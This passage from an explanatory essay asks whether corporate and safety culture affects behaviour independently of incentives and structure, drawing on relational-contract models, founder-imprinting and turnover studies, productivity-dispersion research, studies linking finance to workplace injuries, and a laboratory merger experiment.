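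Once a check has found a fault, the manager knows that it is useful and no longer has to punish blank results from it. Trying an unfamiliar check is still as risky as before, so a pair with one useful check may not find it worthwhile to look for a better one. Chance determines which checks are possible in any given month. Of two pairs that began with the same payoffs and options, one may therefore discover the best check early, while the other discovers a mediocre one and stops there.

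Gibbons and Henderson point out that in this model both parties understand the whole game and play it as well as possible from the start. The worse routine results from bad luck, not from anyone's mistake. This makes it harder to judge a plant's culture by its routines, since a poor routine needn't mean that people there care less about safety. It is also a problem for the structural view, because knowing all the payoffs would not be enough to predict which routine a pair had.

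### Credibility and clarity

At a plant where engineers keep quiet, a manager might sincerely want them to speak up and might promise to act on their reports. Gibbons and Henderson distinguish problems of credibility, where the engineers may not believe the manager will keep the promise, from problems of clarity, where they may not understand what the manager has promised. Most economic models of relational contracts deal only with credibility.

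Gibbons and Henderson's example of a clarity problem comes from banking. After the Swiss bank Credit Suisse bought the American investment bank First Boston, the whole industry did badly for two years, and First Boston's bankers got low bonuses similar to those at rival banks. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals. The Swiss paid bonuses higher than in the earlier years but lower than at other banks, and a crisis followed. The bankers said the policy had always been to match the market, while the Swiss said it was pay for performance. Both policies had led to the same bonuses in the first two years, so nobody had needed to find out which one applied. Either side may have been arguing in bad faith, and Gibbons and Henderson don't try to decide who was right.

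A promise to welcome safety reports can be unclear in the same way. If every repair so far has been quick, staff can't tell whether the manager meant "tell me about any danger" or "tell me about any danger that we can fix without missing a deadline". They find out only when a repair would mean missing a deadline. Staff also have trouble learning what happens to someone who raises a false alarm, or to a manager who ignores a true one, if these events are rare. And when a manager does something unexpected, staff may not know whether they misunderstood the promise or the manager broke it.

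Lincoln Electric, an Ohio maker of welding equipment, faced a similar ambiguity over its workers' discretionary annual bonus. In 1992 its Cleveland operations had an excellent year, but the company lost $46 million because of its overseas expansion. Nobody had ever had to decide whether the Cleveland bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Lincoln accepted the workers' view that it depended on Cleveland's, and took on debt to pay $52 million in bonuses. The next year the workers gave up holidays and vacation time to raise output. Gibbons and Henderson see the payment as an investment in the company's relationship with its workers. But the workers also had another large bonus to earn, so their extra work could reflect gratitude, ordinary incentives, or both.

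### Are expectations just incentives?

A defender of the structural view can object that the silent plant and the open one have different incentives, because an engineer expects a payoff of 4 from reporting a fault at the open plant and −10 at the silent one. Economists who study relational contracts speak similarly. In *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, Watson (2021) notes that almost all contracts combine external enforcement with self-enforcement, in which the parties' own future conduct gives them a reason to comply.

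The objection depends partly on what "incentives" means. Both plants assign the same payoff to each combination of actions, and an auditor who read the bonus plan and the budget would find no difference. If "incentives" includes what people expect of each other, then incentives do explain the silence. But a manager could not end it just by copying the other plant's bonus plan. The manager would have to change those expectations, which most people would call changing the culture.

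Still, the objection is right that the manager in the trust game acts on reports only because keeping the engineers' trust has a higher payoff, and stops once betrayal has a higher one. The game doesn't represent a manager who cares whether people get hurt. If guilt lowered the payoff of betrayal from 16 to 13, trust could last at a discount rate of 0.3, since 13 is below the limit of 14. So the claim that strong enough incentives destroy cooperation whatever people believe is only about beliefs. Values might change how strong those incentives must be, but the game can't be used to determine by how much.

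A stronger reply in defense of the structural view is that supposedly identical firms may differ in ways that nobody has measured. Gibbons and Henderson review several models in which some firms can't sustain the relational contracts that others use, for example because their managers are less patient. In one model, two firms are the same internally, but one has more productive rivals, which lower the market price and leave less profit to sustain cooperation. Social ties could matter too. In *Social and Economic Networks in Corporate Culture*, Easley and O'Hara (2025) model employees who interact both at work and outside it, and whose behavior in one setting affects their behavior in the other. An observer might attribute the differences between such firms to culture when they came from competition or social ties outside work.

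### Possibility and size

These models prove that culture can change behavior even when payoffs are identical and no one is irrational. They don't show that any real pair of plants differs for this reason.

They also don't show how large the effect is. In the trust game, the outcome was open for any D between 4 and 14, but that range came from numbers chosen for the example, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for a refinery. Culture of this kind could matter a great deal if most dangerous workplaces have incentives well inside the range, but it would rarely matter if most are far outside it. The theory can also fit almost any history after the fact. If reporting collapses at a plant, one economist can say that the temptation to ignore reports grew too large, and another can say that people's expectations shifted while the payoffs stayed the same. To tell which explanation is right,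 someone would have to have measured both the payoffs and the expectations before the collapse.

That is difficult partly because culture covers so much. Gorton, Grennan and Zentefis (2021), in *Corporate Culture*, call it an "omnibus term" for norms, values, knowledge and customs, though they report great progress in measuring particular aspects of it. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), who were mainly trying to explain productivity gaps between similar firms, found "perilously little" empirical work on relational contracts inside organizations.

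## Where does a culture come from, and how long can it last?

If the same incentives can support several stable patterns of behavior, something else must explain which one a firm ends up with, and its early history may be part of the explanation. Founders set up a firm's first jobs, rules and rewards, and the habits that form under them may outlast all three. There are two main accounts of how this happens. In one, founders leave an imprint that later managers find hard to remove. In the other, a firm attracts and keeps people who suit it, so its members come to carry its culture.

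### The founder's blueprint

In the 1965 essay "Social Structure and Organizations", the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organizations take on features that are common when they are young and often keep them long afterwards, an idea known as imprinting. For example, industries older than the factory still relied more on unpaid family workers than newer industries did. An old form might survive because it is still the most efficient, because the organization faces little competition, or because traditions and vested interests protect it. Of these, only traditions are clearly cultural. If the old way still works best, culture isn't needed to explain why people keep it.

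Testing the idea requires information about a firm's earliest days, which is hard to get. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) noted that most research on how firms manage employees compared long-lived firms or described a single company. They followed technology firms in Silicon Valley that had at least 10 employees when selected, most of them no more than 10 years old. The firms shared a region, a labor market and a broad sector, so they faced many similar outside pressures.

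The researchers asked each founder whether they had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" when they started the company, and asked the current chief executive about the present. They coded the answers on three dimensions: what ties employees to the firm, how the firm chooses them, and what controls their work. These dimensions allow 36 combinations, but many answers fell into five, which *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes. The shares below are for 93 firms and include near matches.

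| Founder's model | What ties people to the firm | Whom the firm hires | What controls the work | Share of founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Peers | 34% |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit in | Peers | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional norms | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the right skills | The boss | 7% |
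| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Formal procedures | 6% |

The remaining 30 percent of founders described some other mixture.

Founders often brought these ideas from elsewhere, so a firm's culture may begin as a copy of another organization's. The star model resembles academic science, where many founders of medical and research firms had trained. The commitment model draws on family life and on the reputation of Hewlett-Packard. One founder who favored bureaucracy had worked at large technology companies. She planned to hire a personnel specialist when her new firm reached 50 employees, and she wrote an employee handbook well before then, in its first year.

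The founder's model predicted how bureaucratic the firm later became. Firms whose founders had wanted a bureaucracy ended up with more managers and administrators than similar firms, especially those founded on the commitment model. The current chief executive's model did not predict this. Founders were recalling events years later and may have adjusted their stories to match how the firm turned out. But as Baron and colleagues argue, if people were doing that, the current chief executive's answers should have matched the present firm better than the founder's did.

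This is good evidence that a founder's ideas can have lasting effects on a firm's structure. But a firm may keep its layers of managers because nobody has removed them, even if no one there still believes in the founder's reasons for hiring them. This is an example of culture shaping structure, one of the four causal claims.

The models often didn't last. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) reports that only 46 of the 86 firms that began with one of the five models still had the same one when researchers interviewed the chief executive, at which point the typical firm was about six years old. Among the firms that supplied turnover data, 57 percent of those with a founder as chief executive had kept their model unchanged on every dimension, compared with 23 percent of those led by someone else.

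An organization's general principles may last longer than its specific structures. Alexy, Poetz and colleagues (2021) followed eight young ventures and found that their organizational designs changed often, while the founders' broader ideas about how to organize changed less. Eight firms are too few to show how much longer the ideas last, but the finding suggests that a new organization chart is weak evidence that the culture has changed.

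### What happened when firms changed the model

Staff turnover was higher at firms that had moved further from their founder's model, which suggests that the model was more than a story executives tell. Baron and colleagues counted how many of the model's three dimensions had changed between the founder and the current chief executive, and compared this with yearly staff turnover from 1991 to 1995. Their simplest regression implies annual turnover of about 7 percent at a firm where nothing had changed and about 21 percent where all three dimensions had. They reported a difference of only 3.92 percentage points because they squared the difference between two square roots, which understates the gap. The relationship remained strong after they controlled for the firm's age, size and industry and for changes of chief executive.

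The people who left seem to have been mostly long-serving staff. For each dimension that had changed, the share of employees with five or more years at the firm was about 5 percentage points lower, and the share hired in the previous six months was about 5 points higher. Long-serving staff should not have become scarcer if the people leaving were newcomers who had expected the old model. But the researchers had no records of departures, so they inferred who had left from the tenure of the employees who remained.

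A new chief executive affected turnover less than a change in the model did. Turnover was higher in years when the chief executive changed, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in the model. Employees may therefore tolerate a new boss who keeps the old understanding about how the firm treats them. There was also some sign that changing the model caused more turnover when the original chief executive was still in charge. Baron and colleagues suggest that employees resent a broken promise more when the person who made it is still there.

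Hannan and colleagues then followed the firms until June 2001. Of 154 firms with the necessary data, 28 failed. Changing the model roughly tripled the rate of failure. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the model had no clear effect, but only 18 firms did this, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. Changing the model also had no clear effect on whether a firm went public. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, the market value of those that had changed the model under existing leadership grew about 5 percent less per month.

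In the later study, the researchers recorded the change of model before the failures occurred. In the turnover study they couldn't date the change, so high turnover might have led a firm to change its model. Even in the later study, a shared cause could have led to both the change and the failure. Hannan told Stanford GSB (2007) that firms often change how they manage employees to cut costs, and that investors sometimes press for more control when money is short. A firm that is short of money may fail whatever it does about its culture.

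The researchers tried to rule out financial distress as the explanation. The failure study controlled for revenue and venture funding, and the turnover study's result held after controlling for events such as large losses and office closings. In the later study, firms that had changed their model went public at about the same value as the others, so investors apparently hadn't noticed any hidden weakness. These checks make it less likely that financial distress fully explains the results, but revenue is a crude measure of how much trouble a young firm is in.

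The word "model" also covers more than culture. A switch from peer control to formal procedures changes the structure, and a switch from belonging to money probably changes incentives as well as expectations. So the failures don't show that culture has an independent effect. They fit the idea that employees had built their working lives around an understanding with the firm and that breaking it was harmful, as the theory of relational contracts would predict.

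### The people make the place

In a 1987 article called "The People Make the Place", the psychologist Benjamin Schneider emphasized people rather than founding plans. He described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organizations that appeal to them, the organizations hire those who seem to fit, and those who don't fit tend to leave. As the cycle repeats, the members should become more alike. Founders still matter in this account because their goals determine whom the organization first attracts.

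The cycle can preserve good or bad habits. A refinery known for stopping work when in doubt may attract careful engineers and bore impatient ones. A refinery known for heroic repairs under pressure may do the opposite. Van den Steen's model, in which managers prefer to hire people who share their beliefs, leads to a similar result. Schneider's cycle doesn't require managers to have that preference, because bored engineers will leave even if the firm wants to keep them.

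In a 1998 paper, "Personality and Organizations", Schneider and three colleagues tested whether members of an organization have similar personalities. They used questionnaires from about 13,000 managers at 142 US organizations and found that managers in the same organization resembled each other more than chance would predict. The managers also differed by industry, as one would expect if banks and engineering firms attract different people.

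That study compared organizations at one point in time, so it couldn't show that the members were becoming more alike. They might have been equally alike from the start. It also couldn't separate the effect of who applied from the effect of who was hired or who left. A general personality questionnaire reveals little about whether someone will report a near miss.

Jennifer Chatman's 1991 study, "Matching People and Organizations", followed 171 new auditors at eight large US accounting firms. Recruits whose values were closer to the firm's when they arrived were more satisfied and stayed longer, which supports the attrition part of the cycle. But recruits who went through more intensive socialization also came to fit the firm better, so some of the similarity came from learning on the job. The study looked at general work values in a job where safety was not at stake.

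The Stanford results also fit the cycle. After a firm changed its model, employees who had joined under the old one seem to have left in greater numbers. Firms founded on the commitment model hired for cultural fit, and their share of long-serving employees was about 24 percentage points higher than that of comparable bureaucracies.

A safety culture can last longer if its members are taught to be careful than if they are selected for it. If safety depends on careful individuals, a plant loses its safety culture when they leave, but if newcomers learn care from their colleagues, the culture can outlive its original members. Andrew Hopkins's example of the worker who is cautious only at the factory suggests that learning and group pressure explain at least some of workers' caution.

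### A worked example

Suppose a plant has 100 employees, 70 of them safety-minded, meaning they would stop work over a serious doubt. Each year 10 percent of the safety-minded employees leave, along with 20 percent of the others, who find the place slow. The plant replaces everyone who leaves, and 70 percent of its recruits are safety-minded. In the first year it loses 7 safety-minded people and 6 others. About 9 of the 13 replacements are safety-minded, so the number of safety-minded employees rises to about 72. It reaches 77 after five years and eventually levels off at about 82.

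Now suppose a new owner cares more about speed. Safety-minded people become frustrated, and the two exit rates swap. The plant may also hire differently, so that only 40 percent of recruits are safety-minded. The table shows what happens in these cases and two others. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic treats safety-mindedness as a fixed trait.

| What happens | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
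| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful people stay longer, and 70% of recruits are careful | 70% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Careful people leave faster, and 70% of recruits are careful | 70% | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| Careful people leave faster, and 40% of recruits are careful | 70% | 63% | 52% | 44% |
| Careful people stay longer, but staff grows 50% a year and 40% of recruits are careful | 70% | 59% | 49% | 45% |
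| Half the careful people leave in year 1, exits then return to normal, and 40% of recruits are careful | 70% | 51% | 53% | 54% |

Swapping the exit rates alone has surprisingly little effect. After five years, 62 percent of the staff is still safety-minded. Only about 23 of the original 70 safety-minded employees remain, but safety-minded hires have replaced most of the others. The share falls much faster when recruitment changes as well.

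Rapid growth can dilute a culture without driving anyone out. In the growth case, the number of safety-minded employees rises from 70 to about 345, but they become a minority because the plant hires so many other people. Growth does no harm in this example if the plant keeps recruiting as carefully as before, but that is hard when it needs to hire hundreds of people a year. A mass departure, such as several safety researchers leaving an AI company together, does its damage at once. The share of safety-minded employees then barely recovers, because careful people's tendency to stay longer is too weak to make up for the change in recruitment.

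In a real plant, the share of careful people may matter more than these percentages suggest. Suppose a warning has to pass through two people, and each passes it on only if they are safety-minded. The chance that it gets through is 49 percent if 70 percent of the staff are safety-minded, but 19 percent if 44 percent are. Employees who see that their warnings have no effect may stop giving them, and a gradual change in the staff could then cause a sudden change in behavior. Trust in Kreps's game breaks down in a similar way once the temptation to betray it passes a threshold.

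Learning can also help preserve a culture. Newcomers have reason to follow the local habit whatever their personality, so a plant can hire some careless people without losing its culture, as long as they arrive slowly enough to be outnumbered by colleagues who know the habit.

### How quickly a culture fades

Turnover gives a rough timescale for a culture that depends on its members. Annual turnover at the Stanford firms averaged about 13 percent. At that rate, half of a group of employees remain after five years. At 26 percent, half remain after a little over two years, and only 16 percent after six. McInerney's timetable for the Sydney railway is similar, but it isn't based on turnover.

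Hopkins's faster timescale could also be right, since existing employees can change their behavior quickly if managers start to punish it. Turnover matters more when managers remove a reward or a rule without strongly pressing people to behave differently. Old habits can then last as long as enough people expect them of each other.

A new owner can shorten the time a culture lasts by replacing managers, changing whom the firm hires or making careful employees want to leave. But a buyer that keeps the same managers, staff and working arrangements changes little that employees experience, at least at first. If safety then stays good, this may show only that the new owner left the plant alone.

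### Persistence or leftover structure?

What looks like a lasting culture may be structure that nobody changed, as with Amoco's old engineering specifications. After a reorganization, supervisors may still promote the same kind of person, and the old alarm settings may still stop the unit before anyone has to decide.

How a habit fades can help identify what sustained it. A habit sustained by an old rule or machine should survive high turnover but stop when someone removes the rule or machine. A habit that depends on careful individuals should decline as they leave. One that depends on shared expectations may survive the loss of many individuals, then collapse when people stop trusting each other to keep it up.

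People hired after an incentive ends provide especially useful evidence of whether a culture can last without it. Suppose a plant used to pay a bonus for each near-miss report and has stopped doing so. Veterans who still report may do so out of habit from the bonus years, or may be the kind of people the bonus attracted. A recruit who arrives a year later has never earned the bonus. If such recruits report as often as the veterans, and more often than similar recruits at a plant that never paid a bonus, they probably learned to report from their colleagues. The researcher would still have to check that the plant hadn't started hiring people who were already inclined to report, and that supervisors weren't rewarding reports in some other way.

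## Do similar firms perform differently because of culture?

Firms that appear similar often perform very differently, and some of the differences last for years. Economists have mostly studied this for productivity, which is easier to measure than safety. When equipment, labor and materials don't explain why one plant produces more than another, culture is a plausible explanation, but so is anything else the researchers couldn't measure.

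### How large the gaps are

*The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) describes productivity gaps between plants within narrow industries such as saw blade manufacturing. Syverson measures total factor productivity, which is how much a plant makes from a given combination of inputs such as labor, equipment and materials. He calculates that in the average US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured inputs.

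That figure comes from 1977 data, but the gap has not closed since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) compare less extreme plants. The plant at the 75th percentile was about 1.6 times as productive as the one at the 25th in 1987, and about 1.7 times in 2021.

These figures measure output by revenue, so a plant with no local competitors could look productive just because it charges more. Gibbons and Henderson describe a study in which researchers instead counted physical output in 11 industries with uniform products, such as cardboard boxes and white bread, and found a slightly larger spread in productivity.

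The evidence that the same plants stay ahead is weaker when every plant counts equally. In a study of 23 industries, 75 percent of the plants in the top fifth in 1972, weighted by employment, were still in the top two-fifths five years later. The unweighted figure is 47 percent, compared with the 40 percent expected from random reshuffling if no plant closed. Lasting superiority may therefore be mainly a feature of large plants.

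Plants in the same industry can differ in many ways. Chew, Clark and Bresnahan (1990) reduced these differences by studying 41 units of a single US food company, which used essentially the same technology to make nearly identical products for very similar customers. The most productive unit got three times as much output from its inputs as the least productive one. After the researchers controlled for the local labor market, market size, unions, the age of the equipment, product quality and local monopoly power, the best unit was still twice as productive as the worst.

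Comparing the best unit with the worst exaggerates the usual gap. If the units' productivity followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a twofold difference between the best and worst of 41 units would correspond to a ratio of about 1.5 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. That is well below Syverson's 1.92, so having the same owner, technology and customers may remove a good part of the gap. The remaining gap is still large, but the study didn't measure culture, so we can't tell how much of it is cultural.

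### Management practices

The best-measured explanation is that some plants are managed better. For *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015. Plants were required by law to respond. Sixteen questions covered how each plant monitored production, set targets, and rewarded, promoted or dismissed people. Each plant's score was the average of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

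Plants with higher management scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of management scores could account for about 22 percent of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of productivity. Management, technology and workers' skills together accounted for about 44 percent of that productivity gap.

The questions behind these results mostly concern formal structure and incentives, although researchers sometimes treat the results as evidence about culture. For example, one question is about how often the plant tracks performance indicators, and another is about whether it promotes managers for performance or for things like family connections. A plant could score well even if its workers were afraid to report a fault.

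The survey also partly supports the structural view. In 2012 Michigan and Indiana passed right-to-work laws, which weaken unions. Plants there then made more use of structured practices for pay, promotion and dismissal than plants in neighboring states, while their other practices changed little. The laws changed incentives inside the plants, as Andrew Hopkins would expect outside pressure to do.

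About 40 percent of the variation in practices was between plants of the same firm. A company-wide culture can't explain that part, although each plant's own culture might. But Gibbons and Henderson cite research on semiconductor manufacturing in which differences between firms were about three times as large as differences between plants of the same firm, in both the share of usable chips and production time. Whether it is better to study the culture of firms or of individual plants may therefore depend on the industry.

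Well-run firms may adopt good practices because they are already successful, so an experiment provides better evidence. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, the trial included 17 firms with 28 plants. Consultants spent about a month diagnosing problems at every firm, then four more months at 11 of them introducing practices from a list of 38. The practices included recording defects, maintaining machines, paying workers and managers for performance, and keeping the floor tidy to reduce accidents.

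Productivity rose by about 17 percent in the first year at the plants that got the full program. J-PAL lists no result for accidents. The trial is good evidence that practices affect performance, but the consultants changed procedures, incentives and knowledge together, so their separate effects are unknown.

Lack of information was the main reason the firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier. Managers often hadn't heard of the less common practices, and apparently doubted that the simpler ones would be profitable. Jacques Crémer would count some of that shared knowledge as culture. But if outsiders can supply the missing knowledge in four months, this kind of culture is shallower than the kind people usually blame for accidents.

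*Do Management Interventions Last?* reports on a return visit nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used more of the practices and performed better than the comparison plants. Turnover among managers was one of the most common reasons for dropping a practice, which suggests that some practices had depended on particular people. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms.

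Incentives can also change who works at a firm. Gibbons and Henderson cite a company that began paying its windshield installers per windshield. Output per worker rose 44 percent, but only about half of the increase seemed to come from installers responding to the new pay. The rest came from a change in who worked there, as Benjamin Schneider's cycle of attraction and attrition would predict.

### Managers who change stores

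Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2023), in *Managers and Productivity in Retail*, tried to separate the effects of managers from those of practices. They studied two large retail chains, one American and one British, that set most practices centrally and moved managers between stores. If several stores do better under one manager than under others, the manager is probably responsible, whereas a store that does well under every manager probably does so because of something about the store.

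Managers explained between 25 and 35 percent of the variation in productivity between stores, and lasting features of the stores explained more. Pay, tenure and most other recorded facts about the managers did little to predict which managers were good. Stores in a chain had the same owner and broadly the same corporate culture, so that culture can't account for these differences.

Local culture is harder to rule out. If a manager encourages the staff to help each other and they stop when the manager leaves, the analysis attributes the effect to the manager. It attributes the effect to the store if they continue under the next manager, but the store effect also includes location and customers' income. The method therefore can't distinguish a culture that outlasts its leaders, the kind one would most like to detect, from a good location.

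Managers also seem to matter less in other kinds of work than in shops. Metcalfe and colleagues cite studies in which managers explained about 9 percent of the variation in productivity between Italian social security offices and about 7 percent of production differences in car manufacturing. Another study found that hospital managers had no measurable influence on health-related measures of productivity. This may be because shop managers have more scope to affect sales.

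### What executives believe

Few studies measure shared beliefs directly. *Corporate Culture: Evidence from the Field* (Graham, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) comes closer, combining 18 interviews with a survey of 1,348 executives at North American firms. In the survey, 92 percent of executives thought a better culture would make their firm more valuable, but only 16 percent thought their culture was where it should be. 85 percent believed that an ineffective culture makes employees more likely to act unethically or even illegally.

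The survey distinguishes values, which are ideals such as integrity, from norms, which are everyday practices such as being willing to report unethical behavior. The researchers also asked whether formal arrangements such as bonuses and governance helped or hindered the culture. They found no strong relation between a firm's results and how closely it followed its stated values, and concluded that norms matter at least as much as values. This is consistent with Hopkins's doubts about trying to change people's values.

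But most of the results compare an executive's opinion of the culture with the same executive's opinion of its effects. Executives rated, for instance, how much culture affected productivity on a four-point scale from no effect to a big effect. The researchers also define an effective culture as one that promotes the behavior needed to achieve the firm's goals, so we would expect effective cultures to go with success. Only 13 percent of the people on the main mailing lists replied. The researchers found little evidence that enthusiasts were more likely to respond, but the executives were still describing firms that they ran.

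Some executives gave their names, so Graham and colleagues compared their answers with public financial data. Firms with stronger norms were more profitable and had higher market valuations. This is better evidence because the financial results don't depend on the executives' opinions, though the descriptions of the norms still do.

### Praise after success

An executive may think well of their firm's culture because the firm is profitable. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, calls this the halo effect, the psychologist Edward Thorndike's term for the tendency to infer specific qualities from a general impression.

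The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated the effect by telling some groups that they had done well on a task and others that they had done badly, although all had done about equally well. Members told that their group had done well remembered it as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating. Culture questionnaires cover much the same qualities.

In February 2005 *Fortune* ranked the computer maker Dell first among the world's most admired companies. Two years later its performance had slumped, and commentators blamed complacency and a cultural problem that began at the top. Rosenzweig argues that Dell had hardly been complacent, since it had been looking for new markets since the late 1990s.

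Rosenzweig makes the same criticism of popular business books that attribute success partly to strong culture. *Built to Last*, for example, compared 18 outstanding companies with 18 merely good ones, but relied heavily on press articles and interviews from after the companies had succeeded. Over the next five years, more than half of the outstanding companies failed to match the stock market. Some decline is normal for companies chosen at their peak, as Rosenzweig grants, so this doesn't prove that their cultures were unimportant, but it does suggest that the book hadn't found a reliable way to succeed. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because the halo effect biases all the descriptions in the same direction.

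Graham and colleagues tried to correct for this halo effect statistically. A more reliable method is to measure culture before the result is known, or to ask people who don't know the result. In safety research, hindsight makes a refinery's culture look worse after an explosion, and ten years without an accident can make an equally careless refinery look well run.

### What the leftover contains

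Graham and colleagues reason that if two similar firms had exactly the same technology, contracts and other formal inputs but different results, "the difference in output is likely attributable to culture". But researchers can only match firms on the inputs they measure, and culture is only one of the unmeasured things that may differ between them.

Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersion in Dispersion*, list other possible reasons for productivity gaps, including shifts in demand, the quality of inputs, regulation and the cost of changing equipment or staff. Some firms may also be less able to sustain relational contracts because their managers are less patient, as in the models that Gibbons and Henderson review. That impatience would not show in the bonus plan, and it may come from the firm's finances if the manager needs cash this year to pay a lender.

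The unexplained part of the gap therefore can't be used to estimate culture's effect. Culture's total influence could also be larger than that part, because if culture led firms to adopt better practices, that effect would be counted in the part of the gap that practices explain.

### Debt, earnings and injuries

Research on workplace injuries addresses safety more directly, and it shows that a firm's finances affect it. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates rise with a firm's debt, rise when its cash flow suddenly drops, and fall when its cash flow suddenly improves. Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety that firms short of cash often pay their lenders at the expense of obligations whose value is harder to measure or slower to appear.

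An earlier version, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), reports that the link with debt remained after Cohn and Wardlaw controlled for lasting differences between workplaces. In effect, they compared each workplace with itself at other times, so a culture that stayed the same could not have produced the result. Debt might still have affected safety partly by changing the culture.

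Pressure from lenders and investors seems to have similar effects. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened after firms broke the conditions of their loans, which gives creditors more power to demand cost cuts. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found more injuries at firms in years when they met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, perhaps because managers had cut safety spending to do so. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that injury rates in those years were about 6.4 percent lower where unions had a greater presence.

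A change of owner can improve safety as well as harm it. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell significantly after private equity firms bought companies, which is surprising because such buyouts usually add debt. The researchers argue that the companies could concentrate on running their operations well because they no longer had to satisfy the stock market every quarter.

These studies show that incentives and resources affect injuries, but not that they explain all the differences between workplaces. Cohn, Guo and Wang (2022) found that US workplaces with higher injury rates before the COVID-19 pandemic also had higher workplace infection rates in 2020. This was true even among workplaces of the same firm, and infection rates were unrelated to measures of financing constraints. Preventing infection requires different precautions from preventing falls, so some workplaces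 may have had a general habit of taking danger seriously.

That is close to what one would expect if safety culture had an independent effect, but there are other explanations. Crowding and rushed shifts in a warehouse may increase both injuries and infections. A workplace that records injuries conscientiously may also record more infections, which would make a good safety culture look like a bad one. The researchers tested extensively for hidden differences between employers, and firms with higher earlier injury rates also got more COVID-related complaints from employees, which is hard to attribute to careful record-keeping. But a good site safety manager or well-enforced procedures could produce the same pattern without any difference in shared beliefs.

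### From productivity to disasters

Productivity research is most useful here as evidence that bad practices can survive competition. Badly managed factories stay in business even though they can count their defects every day and competitors can take their customers. A refinery with poor process safety may get no comparable warning for decades, so competition is even less likely to eliminate its unsafe habits.

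Experience with smaller problems may help people prepare for larger ones. Metcalfe and colleagues found that store managers who had dealt with more disruptions before the pandemic were better at limiting its damage to productivity. But store managers had months to adapt to the pandemic, while the operators at Texas City had a few hours.

The findings about which practices work apply less well to safety. Bloom and Brynjolfsson's survey gives a plant a higher score for clear targets and strong rewards, whether or not the targets are good for safety. BP's bonus plan at Texas City, which gave half its weight to cost leadership, might have raised the refinery's score. Injury rates are a better guide to safety, but at Texas City they were improving while process safety got worse.

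Because major accidents are rare, it is also very hard to see whether similar plants differ in safety. Suppose 41 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion every year, and another 41 each have a 1 in 500 chance. After ten years, there is a 44 percent chance that the more dangerous group has had no explosion, and only about a 43 percent chance that it has had more explosions than the safer group. A twofold difference in risk, as large as the productivity gap between the food company's best and worst units, could easily go unnoticed for a decade.

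## What do experiments and merger studies show?

Researchers who compare similar firms can't rule out differences that nobody measured. They can instead create small cultures in a laboratory, where they decide what everyone earns. They can also look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one suspected cause and leaves the others roughly unchanged. Mergers are promising natural experiments because they give people new colleagues they didn't choose.

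### A private language for pictures

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, set up "firms" of two students each. Both students had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, the experimenter showed one student, the manager, eight of the pictures in a certain order. The manager described them so that the other student, the employee, could pick out the same eight in the same order. Each student earned $1 per round, minus a third of a cent for every second the round took, so a 50-second round paid each of them about 83 cents and a 130-second round about 57 cents.

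The students swapped roles every round for 20 rounds. They needed long descriptions at first but soon shortened them. One pair began by describing three people looking at two computers, with details of their clothes and hair, and ended up calling the picture "PowerPoint". Other pairs called it "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

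Then one firm, chosen at random, took over the other. For ten more rounds, one of its members managed two employees at once, a former partner and a newcomer from the other firm. In the first round after the merger, the average time jumped to 130 seconds. Newcomers took 146 seconds and former partners took 114. The former partners already knew the manager's language, but they had to wait while the manager explained pictures to the newcomer. The average time rose from 52 seconds over the last five rounds before the merger to 111 seconds over the first five after it, and it rose in all 11 sessions.

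To test whether groups of three are simply slower than pairs, Weber and Camerer ran five more sessions in which groups of three worked together from the start. These groups were as fast as the pairs. The pay formula also stayed the same after the mergers, except that the manager earned the average of what the two employees earned. The difference between the firms' private languages is therefore the most likely cause of the slowdown. But no merger joined two firms that already shared a language, so working with a stranger may have caused part of it.

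The merged firms recovered quickly, averaging 61 seconds in their last five rounds, 9 seconds slower than before the merger. So a shared convention can affect performance while pay stays the same, but these students mostly replaced their old conventions after about ten minutes of work.

Everyone earned more when the employees understood the manager, so they all had good reason to communicate clearly. The private languages they developed are culture in Jacques Crémer's sense of shared knowledge, and they don't involve trust. Weber and Camerer mention similar experiments in which languages developed much less well when the sender had something to hide. Similarly, a refinery operator may know what to call a fault but have a reason not to report it.

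Weber and Camerer call their picture code a metaphor for culture and acknowledge that it leaves out values and norms. They argue that this makes the test conservative, because real firms differ from one another in many more ways. But real firms have manuals, training and months to sort out their differences, so the experiment can't show how large the problem would be for them.

### Forecasts and blame

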